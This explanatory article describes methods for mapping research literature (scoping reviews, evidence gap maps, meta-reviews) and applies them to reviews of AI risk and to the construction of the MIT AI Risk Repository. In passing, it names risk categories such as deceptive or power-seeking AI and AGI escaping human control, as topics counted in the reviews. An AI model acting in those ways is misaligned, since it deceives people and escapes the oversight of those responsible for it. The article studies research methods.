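# Mapping the AI risk literature: scoping reviews, risk repositories and evidence gap maps

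## What it means to map a literature instead of appraising it

Writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from measurements of bias in hiring software to arguments that people could lose control of very capable systems. It includes technical papers, policy reports, company documents and many lists of things that might go wrong. To map this literature, several research groups have gathered documents by a stated method, sorted the contents into categories and counted what falls into each. They mostly do not judge whether the documents are right, so a paper that measures how often a chatbot leaks personal data and a paper that speculates about such leaks can each add one to the same count.

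The methods for mapping a literature are older than the interest in AI risk. Researchers in social policy, medicine and international development created them because they had more studies than anyone could read, and some funders in those fields now use maps to decide what to fund next. A nearly empty category sometimes means that researchers have neglected something important, but the search may also have missed relevant documents, or the people who built the map may have divided the subject in a way that left one category small. Readers need to know how such maps are made to tell which explanation applies.

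### Four kinds of review

The systematic review is the strictest form of review. Reviewers take a narrow question, search for every study that bears on it, judge how far each study's design and conduct make its result trustworthy, and combine the results into an answer. *PRISMA Extension for Scoping Reviews (PRISMA-ScR)* (Tricco, Lillie and colleagues, 2018) describes the typical question as whether an intervention improves particular outcomes in a particular population, compared with a particular alternative. Judging the studies is called critical appraisal, and people who make maps often shorten or drop this step.

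A scoping review suits a looser question, such as what is known about a concept. Reviewers also search by a stated method, but they aim to describe what exists and seldom appraise it. *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* (Campbell, Tricco and colleagues, 2023) quotes a formal definition that allows almost any kind of material, including earlier reviews and writing that contains no data.

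An evidence gap map is a grid, usually with interventions as rows and outcomes as columns. Each cell holds the studies that tested that intervention against that outcome, so users can see which combinations researchers have studied. White, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, note that the most common type is called an "effectiveness map", although it shows where researchers have looked for effectiveness rather than whether the interventions work.

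A meta-review examines other reviews, frameworks or taxonomies (sets of defined categories) rather than primary studies. The aim is to find out what these existing syntheses contain and how they fit together. The closest equivalent in health research is the overview of systematic reviews. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks copied from published frameworks, is a less familiar kind of meta-review.

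| Step | Systematic review | Scoping review | Evidence gap map | Meta-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this intervention change these outcomes? | What exists on this subject, and in what terms? | Which combinations of intervention and outcome have studies? | What do existing reviews or frameworks contain? |
| Search | Several databases, for primary studies | Databases, reference lists, journals, organisations; terms may change along the way | Several databases, for reviews and primary studies, finished or ongoing | Databases and other sources, for reviews or frameworks |
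| Screening | Criteria fixed in advance | Criteria sometimes refined after some reading | Criteria fixed in advance, applied to a larger pile | Criteria for reviews or frameworks |
| Extraction | Results, effect sizes, study features | Study features, often with findings in words | A few study features | Conclusions, or categories and definitions |
| Coding | Features that may explain differing results | Themes fixed in advance or drawn from the documents | Rows, columns and filters of a framework | A common set of categories |
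| Appraisal | Required | Optional | Recommended in Campbell maps, not required | Expected in overviews of systematic reviews; otherwise variable |
| Presentation | A combined answer, in numbers or prose | Tables and a descriptive account | An interactive grid with a descriptive report | A combined summary or taxonomy |

The labels are less settled than the columns suggest. Campbell and colleagues cite a catalogue of 48 review types, and they found writers using "scoping" and "mapping" as synonyms, as complements and as names for different things. Two years later, Pollock, Hasanoff and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritising methodological research questions for scoping reviews, mapping reviews*, still said that mapping reviews and gap maps lacked well-established definitions. Checking what a review team did at each step is safer than relying on the name in the title.

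### Where the methods come from

Most scoping reviews are based on the framework that Arksey and O'Malley (2005) set out in *Scoping studies*. They had been reviewing research on services for carers of people with mental health problems, and they turned their own procedure into five stages: identify the question, find the studies, select among them, chart the data, and report. "Charting" means filling in the same form for each study (who took part, what the service was, what the researchers measured). Their search produced 3,867 references, of which they obtained about 480 in full and kept 204. They set the selection criteria after a first look at the references, which a systematic reviewer would avoid because criteria written late can favour what the reviewer already expects. Arksey and O'Malley accepted this as a consequence of asking a broad question. The work took the equivalent of three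 full-time staff six months.

They also added an optional sixth element, consultation, which proved important for finding gaps. The studies in their review tended to measure effectiveness by changes in carers' burden, stress or knowledge. The carers, managers and organisations they consulted also included benefits to the person receiving care, to the whole family and, in the long term, to society. Counting the existing studies alone would not have revealed this difference, because the count would cover only the measures researchers already use.

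Thirteen years later, Tricco and colleagues published a checklist of what a scoping review should report. They began with the 27 items of PRISMA, the checklist for systematic reviews, and put them to an expert panel over three rounds of voting. An item stayed only if 85% of the panel clearly agreed with it. The final version has 20 required items and 2 optional ones, and is also intended for evidence maps. The checklist governs only reporting, so a team can follow it fully and still have searched in the wrong places, although readers will be able to see where it searched.

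Gap maps have a separate origin. *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran and White, 2018) traces evidence mapping to 2003, when a group at Yale mapped research on complementary medicine and the EPPI-Centre, a British evidence-synthesis group, mapped studies of personal development planning for students. The intervention-by-outcome grid owes most to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds evaluations of development programmes. 3ie made its first gap map in 2010, on the health and nutrition effects of agricultural projects (Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues, 2013, *Evidence Gap Maps*). The purpose was partly to guide funding. 3ie funded 14 studies on how to raise demand for agricultural insurance after a later map showed little research on the subject (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017, *3ie evidence gap maps*).

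The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social research, then adopted the format. *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran, 2020) introduced Campbell's first two published maps, one of 396 studies on agroforestry and one of 166 on programmes for people with disabilities in poorer countries. Guidance by White and colleagues, from the same year, sets out the procedure. A team first builds the framework, preferably from a widely accepted classification and in consultation with likely users. It aims for four to six broad headings on each side of the grid, each with a handful of subcategories. White and colleagues warn that the people consulted will press for more because they want to see their own programmes named, and that a finely divided grid is hard to use and hard to code consistently. After a trial run on 20 or 30 studies, the team codes the rest, recording what each one tested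 and measured but generally not what it found. Because maps are broad, teams normally screen 15,000 to 30,000 records, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a systematic review.

Campbell and colleagues think the fixed framework gives gap maps a real advantage over scoping reviews. Without one, they argue, reviewers infer the gaps themselves, and a team that hopes to do a certain study next may well conclude that the literature lacks it. This is a fair criticism of scoping reviews, but a framework doesn't guarantee that gap maps avoid the problem, because somebody chose the rows and columns too. Although the framework makes that choice visible so that others can dispute it, a risk or an outcome that nobody thought to list will be missing from the map altogether instead of appearing as an empty cell.

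### Who judges quality, and when

Maps tend not to appraise the studies they contain, but this is not a rule. Campbell and colleagues make the common claim that mapping approaches in general do not appraise studies, yet the Campbell Collaboration's guidance, which shares an author with their paper (Howard White), recommends appraisal.

Appraising the quality of included studies is generally optional in a scoping review. Arksey and O'Malley left appraisal out of their method and acknowledged that, as a result, it will not necessarily find gaps that exist because the research on a subject is poor. The panel behind the 2018 checklist was divided at first. Only 40% of the members who took part online initially backed an item on the risk of bias in individual studies, the lowest support for any item in that group. The item was kept as optional, and both appraisal items in JBI's *Appendix 10.2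 PRISMA ScR Extension Fillable Checklist* begin with "If done".

Staff at 3ie rate how much confidence each systematic review deserves and colour it green, orange or red on the map. They do not rate impact evaluations, the primary studies that compare what happened under a programme with what would have happened without it, so these all appear in grey. Snilstveit and colleagues explained in 2017 that a detailed appraisal takes two to four hours and requires advanced statistical skill, and that a map often holds hundreds of evaluations. Appraising 300 evaluations would take 600 to 1,200 hours.

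White and colleagues recommend but do not require quality appraisal in Campbell maps. They prefer that teams appraise every included study. Teams that appraise only the systematic reviews should record the design of each primary study so that users can filter by it. The guidance advises against appraising nothing, because users need to know how much confidence the evidence deserves as well as how much of it there is. Practice varies. The protocol for *Health, social care and technological interventions to improve functional ability*, a map of research on older adults, makes quality appraisal one of its five stages. *Systematic mapping of threats to U.S. beef production* used no formal appraisal tool and describes that as typical of evidence mapping.

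Even a map with full ratings does less than a systematic review. The ratings show how far to trust each study, but someone still has to work out what the trustworthy studies show together.

### Twenty studies in nine cells

To see the differences, suppose a team wants to know what researchers have studied about making AI hiring tools safer. It finds twenty studies and places each in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Nobody has yet written a systematic review on any part of the subject.

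| | Wrong decisions | Unfair treatment | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Human review | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff training | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top right-hand cell is empty because no study in the collection tests whether outside audits prevent data leaks. Snilstveit and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, call a cell with few or no evaluations an "absolute gap". The zero describes only these twenty studies, so it doesn't by itself show that a new study needs funding. If the team searched only computer science databases, for example, it would have missed any work on audits and leaks in law journals. The gap also depends on how the team defined the columns. If it had merged the second and third into one column called "harm to applicants", the same studies would give the top row a 2 and a 7, with no empty cell.

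Suppose that all six studies of human review and wrong decisions are well designed. A seventh study might add very little, but there is no systematic review to combine the six, which 3ie calls a "synthesis gap". (3ie also uses the term when the last good review is more than four years old or newer studies have since appeared.) White and colleagues note that if a map contains only systematic reviews, an empty cell shows a gap in synthesis, not a gap in evidence. A reviews-only map of the hiring example would be blank in all nine cells, even though twenty studies exist. Likewise, in a meta-review of frameworks, a risk that is missing from the published lists may still have been studied in plenty of experiments.

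The seven studies of audits and unfair treatment fill the largest cell in the grid. Suppose that each asked managers whether an audit had made their hiring fairer, and that none compared audited firms with others. Managers who have paid for an audit have some reason to say that it worked. Nobody would then know whether audits reduce unfair treatment, yet on an unappraised map this would look like the best-covered of the nine questions. A funder who relied on the counts would spend the money elsewhere. Arksey and O'Malley warned that their method could miss this kind of gap. It would show up if the mapmakers had rated the primary studies, or if a filter hid every study without a comparison group, which would leave the cell empty.

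Adding up the results of the seven studies does not help much either. Saran and White criticise the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, an unusual map that plots what each study found as well as what it examined, for encouraging "vote-counting". Readers tally favourable results against unfavourable ones without weighing the size of the effects or combining them properly. Seven favourable results from weak surveys would therefore look like overwhelming evidence.

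### What a count measures

Counts can mislead when the same study is counted more than once. In the hiring example each study sits in one cell, but real studies often measure several outcomes and so appear in several cells. White and colleagues advise map-makers to state the total number of studies, because adding up the bubbles gives too high a figure. A single study can also be counted several times if it produces several papers. One Canadian trial of housing for homeless people, *Chez Soi*, accounts for around 20 of the primary studies in a map of research on homelessness, so a reader could easily mistake one large project for a busy field.

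Even a perfect count of studies would measure attention, or how much researchers have written about a subject. Attention depends on what funders will pay for, which data are easy to get, and what journals tend to publish. A risk's importance depends mainly on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If leaks from hiring tools became ten times as common next month, the column for data leaks would still hold two studies.

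A high count probably carries some information about importance, since researchers tend to work on what matters. But people who look for neglected risks reason in the opposite direction, taking a *low* count as a sign that something important needs more work. Both readings are possible for the same cell, and choosing between them requires information from outside the map, such as records of harm, expert judgement or an argument about how the harm would come about. White and colleagues expect research commissioners to set a map beside their own knowledge of priorities before they commission anything. When 3ie first presented its maps in public, three speakers from the development field warned the audience not to take the gaps at face value, according to *‘Gap maps’ show the holes in development evidence*, a news report on the launch. One of them, from Oxfam, pointed to the strict standard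 that a study had to meet to be included in the grid.

### Why AI risk invited mapping

Before anyone tried to map the risks of AI, governments, companies, academics and campaigners had already drawn up many lists of them for their own purposes. The lists overlapped, but their terms were inconsistent. "Privacy" might mean that a model repeats personal details from its training data or that a state uses AI to watch its citizens, while "misuse" and "malicious use" often mean the same thing. A person comparing two lists could not easily tell whether their writers disagreed about the dangers or only used different words. Sorting the risks into one taxonomy is a sensible way to address this problem, which a systematic review would not have solved.

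Much of the AI risk literature would not suit a systematic review, because forecasts, conceptual arguments and proposed frameworks contain no measured effects to combine. Scoping reviews can include them, since Tricco and colleagues explicitly allow sources such as blogs, websites, interviews and opinions. Gap maps in the 3ie style require studies of interventions and have covered AI more narrowly, as in a Campbell map on AI and equity. The mix of sources also makes appraisal harder, because a tool for finding flaws in a randomised trial is of little use for assessing an argument about machines that do not yet exist. People mapping AI risk have therefore had a reason, apart from budget, not to appraise quality.

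Maps also go out of date quickly. Saran and White consider a map more than two or three years old a poor guide to research priorities, and they want yearly updates in rapidly changing fields, as AI is. Each time new documents arrive, coders must decide again which terms mean the same thing. If they treat "misuse" and "malicious use" as one risk, they get one well-filled category instead of two thinner ones, either of which may look neglected.

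## A scoping review of the ethics of generative AI

Generative AI models, such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, produce text, images, sound or other material on request. As these products reached the public, from about 2021, researchers wrote more about their ethics than most people could keep up with. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) sorted the contents of 179 papers into 378 ethical issues and ranked the topics by how often they came up. The paper describes its method in enough detail for readers to work out why a topic seems to have received a lot of attention or very little. Hagendorff also distrusts much of the literature he reviewed.

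### From 1,674 search results to 378 issues

On 30 October 2023, Hagendorff searched Google Scholar, arXiv (a site for preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed) and Elicit (an AI-based search engine for papers). He added PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, on 21 December. Of his 29 keyword queries, 24 paired "ethic" or "risk" with a term such as "language model", "text-to-image" or "Midjourney". The other five concerned AI safety or alignment (training AI systems to act in line with human values). He kept the first 25 results of each query, or the first 50 from Elicit, and excluded anything published before 2021. This gave 1,674 results, or 1,120 without duplicates.

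Papers had to be in English, be available online and discuss the ethics of generative AI for at least several paragraphs. Hagendorff excluded purely technical research, surveys of people's opinions and anything that wasn't a scientific paper, such as books, policy papers and white papers. That left 162 documents. He found 17 more by checking their reference lists and watching for new publications until 22 January 2024, though at this stage he accepted only overviews, literature reviews and taxonomies.

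He went through each paper paragraph by paragraph and labelled any passage that discussed a harm, a benefit, a principle or a recommendation. He created labels as he met new ideas, rather than working from a preset list, until the papers yielded nothing new. On a second pass he merged labels that meant the same thing and grouped the remaining 378 into 19 topic areas.

Other reviewers choose their categories before the review begins. For *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a scoping review of the dangers of AI to workers, the first author drew up 14 categories, and the review team did not add or change any. The categories may have been good ones, but coders who start with 14 categories may also fit whatever they read into them. Hagendorff's approach leaves more room for surprises but is harder for someone else to reproduce, and he concedes that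 his topic areas overlap and are partly subjective.

He did not appraise the papers either. He thought some of the preprints were poor and kept them because they met the criteria.

### Crowded and thin topics

Fairness was by far the most discussed topic. Safety came second, followed by harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. Next came the risks of interacting with chatbots, security, education, alignment, cybercrime, governance, jobs, transparency and evaluation. Sustainability, art, copyright and the effects on writing and research ranked near the bottom. A miscellaneous group covers subjects that papers raised rarely or vaguely, such as accountability.

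Hagendorff ranked the topics by number of mentions, although he describes the result as a "descending order of importance". One paper can contribute several mentions. The order also depends on how he divided the topics. His fairness category includes biased outputs, the concentration of power in large AI companies, unequal access in poorer countries and the lack of diversity among AI researchers. If he had made concentration of power a separate topic, fairness would have had fewer mentions and the new topic might have looked neglected. Safety and alignment, however, are separate topics, ranked second and ninth, although both cover deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Combining them would have brought their total closer to that of fairness.

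Hagendorff acknowledges that the search also influenced the results. Some queries were specifically about safety, which probably helped it rank second. No query mentioned fairness, bias or privacy, so it is harder to attribute fairness's first place to the search terms. Twelve of the 29 queries named image generation or an image product, yet art and copyright still ranked near the bottom, which suggests that authors wrote less about them.

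Some of the gaps that Hagendorff reports are less convincing. He criticises the literature for concentrating on language models and text-to-image models and for rarely considering agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or models that combine several media. But many of his search queries named language models or image generators, and none named agents, audio or video. The choice of queries probably explains part of that gap, and so does the date of the search, since agents were not yet in wide use.

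Hagendorff also reports that accountability and trustworthiness were less prominent than in earlier scoping reviews. Those reviews covered ethics guidelines, in which organisations announce principles such as accountability. He excluded policy papers, so the apparent decline may come partly from comparing two kinds of document.

The lack of attention to animals looks more like real neglect. Any of the general ethics queries could have matched a paper on how generative AI affects animals, yet Hagendorff found the literature concerned only with humans. He has written about AI and animals himself, so he was well placed, and perhaps inclined, to notice the omission. He adds that papers often don't specify which groups of people a harm would affect.

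### How repetition raises a count

Most of the literature focuses on harms and gives little space to benefits. Hagendorff suggests that his search queries may have caused this, because they included "risk" but not "benefit" or "chance". He also suggests that people pay more attention to bad news, and that part of ethics exists to identify wrongs.

He also argues that some risks have become prominent because papers repeat them from one another. His main example is the claim that language models can help people create pathogens. He cites five papers that make this claim, but when he followed the references back, he found only a handful of experiments, and these did not show that a model helped more than an ordinary search engine would.

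A hypothetical example shows how such repetition affects a map. Suppose a laboratory finds that a chatbot sometimes repeats email addresses from its training data. Six ethics papers cite the finding and discuss it in two paragraphs each. Two literature reviews then summarise the six papers in four paragraphs each. A mapmaker who follows Hagendorff's inclusion rules and counts every paragraph as a mention would get the following result.

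| Documents | Mentions in the map | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report, excluded as purely technical | 0 | 1 |
| Six ethics papers | 12 | 0 |
| Two literature reviews | 8 | 0 |
| All documents in the map | 20 | 0 |

The map shows 20 mentions of the leak across eight documents, but the only experiment is outside the collection. Even a paper arguing that the laboratory had made a mistake would raise the count, because it would also discuss the risk. Literature reviews inflate the count further because they restate what others have written, and all 17 documents that Hagendorff added at the end were overviews of some kind.

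A higher count would reflect more support if each of the six papers had tested a different chatbot or reached the same worry by an independent argument. A reader can't tell from the total whether they did. Someone has to trace the references, and Hagendorff's paper describes doing so in detail only for the pathogen claim.

His inclusion rules also matter for his complaint that the literature lacks evidence. Because he excluded purely technical research, he was bound to end up with papers that cite measurements more often than they make them. This doesn't undermine the pathogen example, because following references back leads to the technical work wherever it was published, but it weakens any general conclusion about how much evidence existed.

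He offers fairly thin evidence against two other popular claims. The first is that models leak personal information. He cites a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues, in which language models were bad at connecting personal details with the right person. He considers that connection necessary for a real violation of privacy, but people might also consider it a violation if their phone number appeared in a stranger's chat. On carbon emissions, he cites Tomlinson and colleagues (2023), who estimated that AI systems emit less than humans doing the same tasks. Lower emissions per task are weak evidence about total emissions, because people may ask AI to do many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

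Hagendorff also says that claims about cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses had gone beyond the evidence, and he calls deceptive or power-seeking AI "fictitious threats". These judgements concern the models and studies available by early 2024. Current models are far more capable, so newer evidence is needed to judge whether the same fears are justified now. His point about counting would hold even if a much-repeated claim later turned out to be true, because repeating a claim doesn't support it.

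### Sixteen papers on artificial general intelligence

An older review shows how much a strict rule about sources can reduce the number of papers included. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) examined the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at or above the human level. The team searched three academic databases on 26 August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles. The search returned 136 records, of which 11 survived screening. Another five articles came from reference lists, for a total of 16.

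Half of the 16 studies were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, two examined whether existing risk standards or international law are adequate for AGI, and one surveyed people's perceptions. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories, including AGI escaping human control, AGI with unsafe goals and a careless race to build it first.

The paper's title calls it a systematic review, but its methods section describes no tool for appraising individual articles. McLean and colleagues relied on peer review as a filter, so they could say what kind of support each article offered, but not how sound any particular argument or model was. They did find a weakness in most of the articles. Only three described what the AGI in question would do, and most formal methods of risk assessment need at least some description of a system's tasks and goals.

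Sixteen articles are a poor measure of how much people had written about AGI by 2020. McLean and colleagues mention an earlier review, by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), with 314 references, fewer than a third of them peer-reviewed journal articles. They excluded books, preprints and conference papers, though they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. They found nothing on military uses of AGI, although a 2017 survey had identified military connections in nine of 45 AGI projects. They suggest that such research may be secret or may not deal with risk. They would also have missed any work published outside journals.

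Three years later, Hagendorff found that safety, including the dangers of AGI, was the second most discussed topic in his collection. Interest had certainly grown, but he also included preprints, which McLean and colleagues had excluded, so comparing the two reviews can't show how much of the difference comes from that growth. Each review covers only the papers its search found on particular dates. The MIT AI Risk Repository has since used both as sources.

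### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) extend coverage of the literature on the risk of losing control of AI to 27 September 2024. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic literature, for papers that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They conducted an integrative narrative review, which means that they interpreted the papers as a body instead of counting topics. They looked for unstated assumptions in the papers.

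Bareis and colleagues expected the standards of the two indexes to guarantee careful argument, but they report a literature full of bold claims with little support. The papers don't define AGI clearly, and almost none discuss the chips, money and institutions that advanced AI would need. If this is right, peer review ensures quality less reliably than McLean and colleagues assumed. Bareis and colleagues also found the kind of repetition that worried Hagendorff. Several papers cited the same survey, in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and those citations add no evidence beyond the survey itself.

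Their conclusions warrant some caution. They approached the papers as critics, looking for omissions and dramatic language, and believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Their search terms favoured the most speculative writing, because a technical paper on controlling AI systems need not mention extinction. They also could not consider tests of the more capable models released since their search.

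Reviews of nearly the same subject can collect very different texts if their inclusion rules differ. The supplement to *AI Risk* (2026), a review of how researchers understand the term "AI risk", also lists 81 texts, but only ones that discuss what a risk is. A paper that described ten prominent dangers without discussing this would be excluded. The list includes the review by McLean and colleagues and many texts on the European Union's AI Act and on public perceptions.

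Several other recent reviews cover narrower subjects. They include *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, which updated its search in July 2025, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. It codes which risks each benchmark specified, how it measured them and whether the measurement was valid. Each benchmark for privacy leaks is an attempt, good or bad, to measure the problem, so a high count of benchmarks means something different from a high count of paragraphs about leaks, which may all be based on one experiment.

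Some reviews now record or restrict the kinds of evidence they count. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025) reports what type of evidence the literature offers for the harms of generative AI in computing education, and warns against treating a harm's prominence in the literature as a sign of its severity. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) screened 735 records on AI risks to people under 18 and accepted only empirical studies. This rule excludes papers that merely repeat a claim, but it also excludes any risk that nobody has yet studied, however serious.

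## How the MIT AI Risk Repository was built

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks copied from published frameworks. A team based mainly at the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland released it in August 2024. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described a first version with 777 entries from 43 documents. The database had grown to 1,725 entries from 74 documents by March 2026, when the journal *Patterns* published the work as *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

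An entry is one category or subcategory of risk from one document. If ten documents each list privacy leaks, the database gains ten entries, so the total of 1,725 entries is far higher than the number of distinct risks. Summaries of the repository make this easy to miss. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon on an earlier version, refers to 1,612 "unique risk entries", which a reader could take to mean 1,612 different risks.

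### The search and the exclusions

Slattery and colleagues wanted documents whose main purpose was to classify the risks of AI across more than one industry and place. They registered their protocol publicly in April 2024. On 4 April they searched Scopus and seven preprint servers, including arXiv and SSRN, for records in English. To match, a record needed at least one term from each of these groups in its title, abstract or keywords:

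- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

This gave them 17,288 records. They list "overview" among their search terms, but the published search string doesn't contain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a widely cited paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that is now in the collection, could have matched only if its abstract or keywords mentioned a framework, taxonomy or review. The string has no term for language models or machine learning either, though most papers on those subjects probably contain "AI" somewhere. A bigger limitation is that Scopus and the preprint servers hold little of what governments, companies and think tanks publish on their own websites, and these organisations have written many of the lists the team was looking for.

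The team also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials because pilot searches suggested that they would add a lot of reading but few relevant documents. It excluded documents not in English because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. It left out documents about a single sector, location or product (DALL-E, for example) and those that only discussed other people's frameworks.

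Slattery and colleagues added two more exclusions after registering the protocol. One removed documents about a single category of risk, such as a paper only about types of unfair decision-making. The other removed documents about the sources of risk in general or about procedures for assessing it. The team called its study a systematic review, and late changes like these are less accepted in systematic reviews than in scoping reviews, where they are common.

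Because the rule excludes single-category documents, a risk with a large specialist literature is counted only when a general framework mentions it. A detailed taxonomy of algorithmic bias, for example, adds nothing to the count for bias. The team doesn't seem to have applied the rule strictly to later additions. Hammond and colleagues (2025) write only about risks from AI systems that interact with each other, and Coghlan and Parker (2023) only about harm to animals. The team coded each document under just one of the repository's 24 subdomains. Both may well be worth including, but someone whose specialist taxonomy of privacy risks was rejected could fairly ask why these two were accepted.

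### Screening with a machine's help

The team used ASReview to speed up the screening of 17,288 titles and abstracts. The program learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. Two people screened independently, after first practising on the same 23 records and agreeing on 21 of them.

Reviewers first mark a random sample of records, in this case 264, as relevant or irrelevant. The program then estimates how likely each unmarked record is to be relevant by comparing its words with those in the marked records, giving more weight to unusual words. It shows the reviewers the record with the highest score, recalculates the scores after they mark it, and repeats. If the scores are reasonably accurate, nearly all the relevant records come up early, and the reviewers can stop long before the end of the queue.

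Deciding when to stop is the hard part. The team followed a procedure by Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), which tells reviewers to continue until four conditions hold:

1. They have found and accepted every "key paper", meaning a paper that they already knew to be relevant.
2. They have screened at least twice as many records as they estimate to be relevant in the whole set.
3. They have screened more than 10% of the set.
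4. None of the last 50 records was relevant.

With 17,288 records, the third condition alone requires screening at least 1,729. The second depends on how many records in the random sample were relevant. If three of the 264 had been relevant, for example, the reviewers would have estimated about 200 relevant records overall and would have had to screen at least 400.

The fourth condition is weaker than it sounds. If 1% of the unread records were relevant, a random run of 50 would still contain none of them about 60% of the time. The actual run isn't random, because the program shows the best candidates first. The records after it should be even less likely to be relevant, but only if the program ranks them well.

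The reviewers' four key papers were the AGI review by McLean and colleagues, a taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, and papers by Steimers and Schneider and by Critch and Russell. When the reviewers had met the other three conditions, only three of these papers had come up, so they had good reason to doubt the ranking. The program had placed the missing paper several thousand records further down, which Slattery and colleagues attributed to a bug in the model.

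They switched to a different model, a neural network that works from a numerical representation of each text's meaning instead of its individual words. The missing paper appeared within the first two records for both reviewers. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. As a last check, they used the first type of model to go back through records they had already rejected, stopping when another 50 had turned up nothing relevant.

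The team screened 7,945 records (46%) and never read the other 9,343. Changing the model was a safeguard, because the second model could rank higher any other papers that the first had ranked low for the same reason. But the reviewers discovered the problem only because they knew which paper to look for. A relevant document that they had never heard of, and that both models ranked low, would still be among the 9,343. Four test papers are too few to estimate how many such documents there are.

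In full-text screening, one person read every document that had passed the first stage, and a second person read 10% of them. The two agreed on every document they both read.

### Where the 74 documents came from

The procedure's target of catching 95% of the relevant records applies only to records that the search returned. Most of the documents now in the repository came from outside that search.

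| Route | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 21 | 28% |
| Citation searching and expert suggestions for the first version | 22 | 30% |
| Suggestions, May 2024 to March 2025 | 22 | 30% |
| Suggestions, March to December 2025 | 9 | 12% |
| Total | 74 | 100% |

Citation searching means going through the reference list of each included document and then through every later document that cites it. The team also sent its provisional list to experts, including people who had written the documents on it, and asked what was missing.

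Recall is the proportion of all relevant documents that a search finds. The database search supplied 21 of the 43 documents in the first version, or 49%. At least seven of the documents the team added later date from 2018 to 2023, so they were already available when it ran the search. Including them gives 21 out of 50, or 42%. This estimate of recall is rough. Some of the 50 documents are from 2024 and may have come out after 4 April, which would make the estimate too low. Eligible documents that nobody has found yet would make it too high.

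One of the seven, *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt and colleagues (2018), was on arXiv and has both "AGI" and "review" in its title. The search and screening missed it either because its abstract lacked the words "risk", "harm" and "hazard" or because it was in the unread half of the search results. Two of the others are UK government papers from 2023, which the preprint servers probably did not hold.

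The database searches had a recall of less than half, so it's good that the team also looked elsewhere. But this makes the repository depend heavily on whom the team knows and whom those people read. People who write general frameworks tend to recommend work from their own circles. Stephen Casper, who co-authored the repository, also helped to write the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report, both of which entered the collection through updates. Almost anyone would have included them, so this isn't a sign of favouritism, but it does show that some of the people compiling this literature also write it.

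The dependence has grown because the updates have relied on recommendations instead of a new database search. For documents published since April 2024, the repository is closer to a well-informed reading list than to the result of a systematic search. A risk that became prominent in 2025 among researchers outside the team's network could be missing from the database for that reason alone.

### Copying out the risks

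Five authors extracted the risks. For each risk, they recorded the page number and the name and description of its category and any subcategory. They tested the extraction form on random samples and met regularly to settle disagreements, but only one person worked on each document. They kept to the original wording and tried not to guess what a writer meant.

Two of the 74 documents contained nothing the team could code. One is an AI Verify Foundation test report on a credit-risk model, and the other is a paper by Sharma (2024) on the benefits and concerns of AI. Slattery and colleagues leave both out when they calculate the percentage of documents that mention each domain of risk, so those percentages are based on 72 documents.

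The remaining 72 are not all independent. They include three papers by Weidinger and colleagues that develop much the same taxonomy, and the two editions of the International AI Safety Report. When a team revises its own list, each risk it keeps gets another entry. Slattery and colleagues removed some of the repetition that troubled Hagendorff by excluding documents that merely discuss other people's frameworks. Some remains because they accepted literature reviews that organise existing risks into a new classification, including Hagendorff's.

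### Fitting a taxonomy to the entries

The team then needed categories. Hagendorff had created his as he read, while the reviewers of workplace hazards had fixed theirs beforehand. Best-fit framework synthesis, which Carroll and colleagues (2011) demonstrated in a health review, combines the two approaches. Researchers start with an existing set of categories and sort their material into it. They then look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the categories to include them, and repeat the process until all the relevant material fits.

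This is quicker than starting from nothing, but, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the first framework continues to shape how coders see everything else. Coders change the categories when items don't fit at all, but not when items fit tolerably well, even if a quite different scheme would have suited those items better.

The repository has two taxonomies because its source documents classify risks in two ways. Some classify them by how they come about, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", and others by the type of hazard or harm, with categories such as "Misuse". A single scheme could not cover both, so every entry gets one set of codes for its causes and another for its subject.

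#### The Causal Taxonomy

The team started its classification of causes from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which was highly cited, simple and clearly defined. Yampolskiy classifies AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently, for example by improving themselves). Combining the two times with the four causes gives eight pathways, which he labels A to H.

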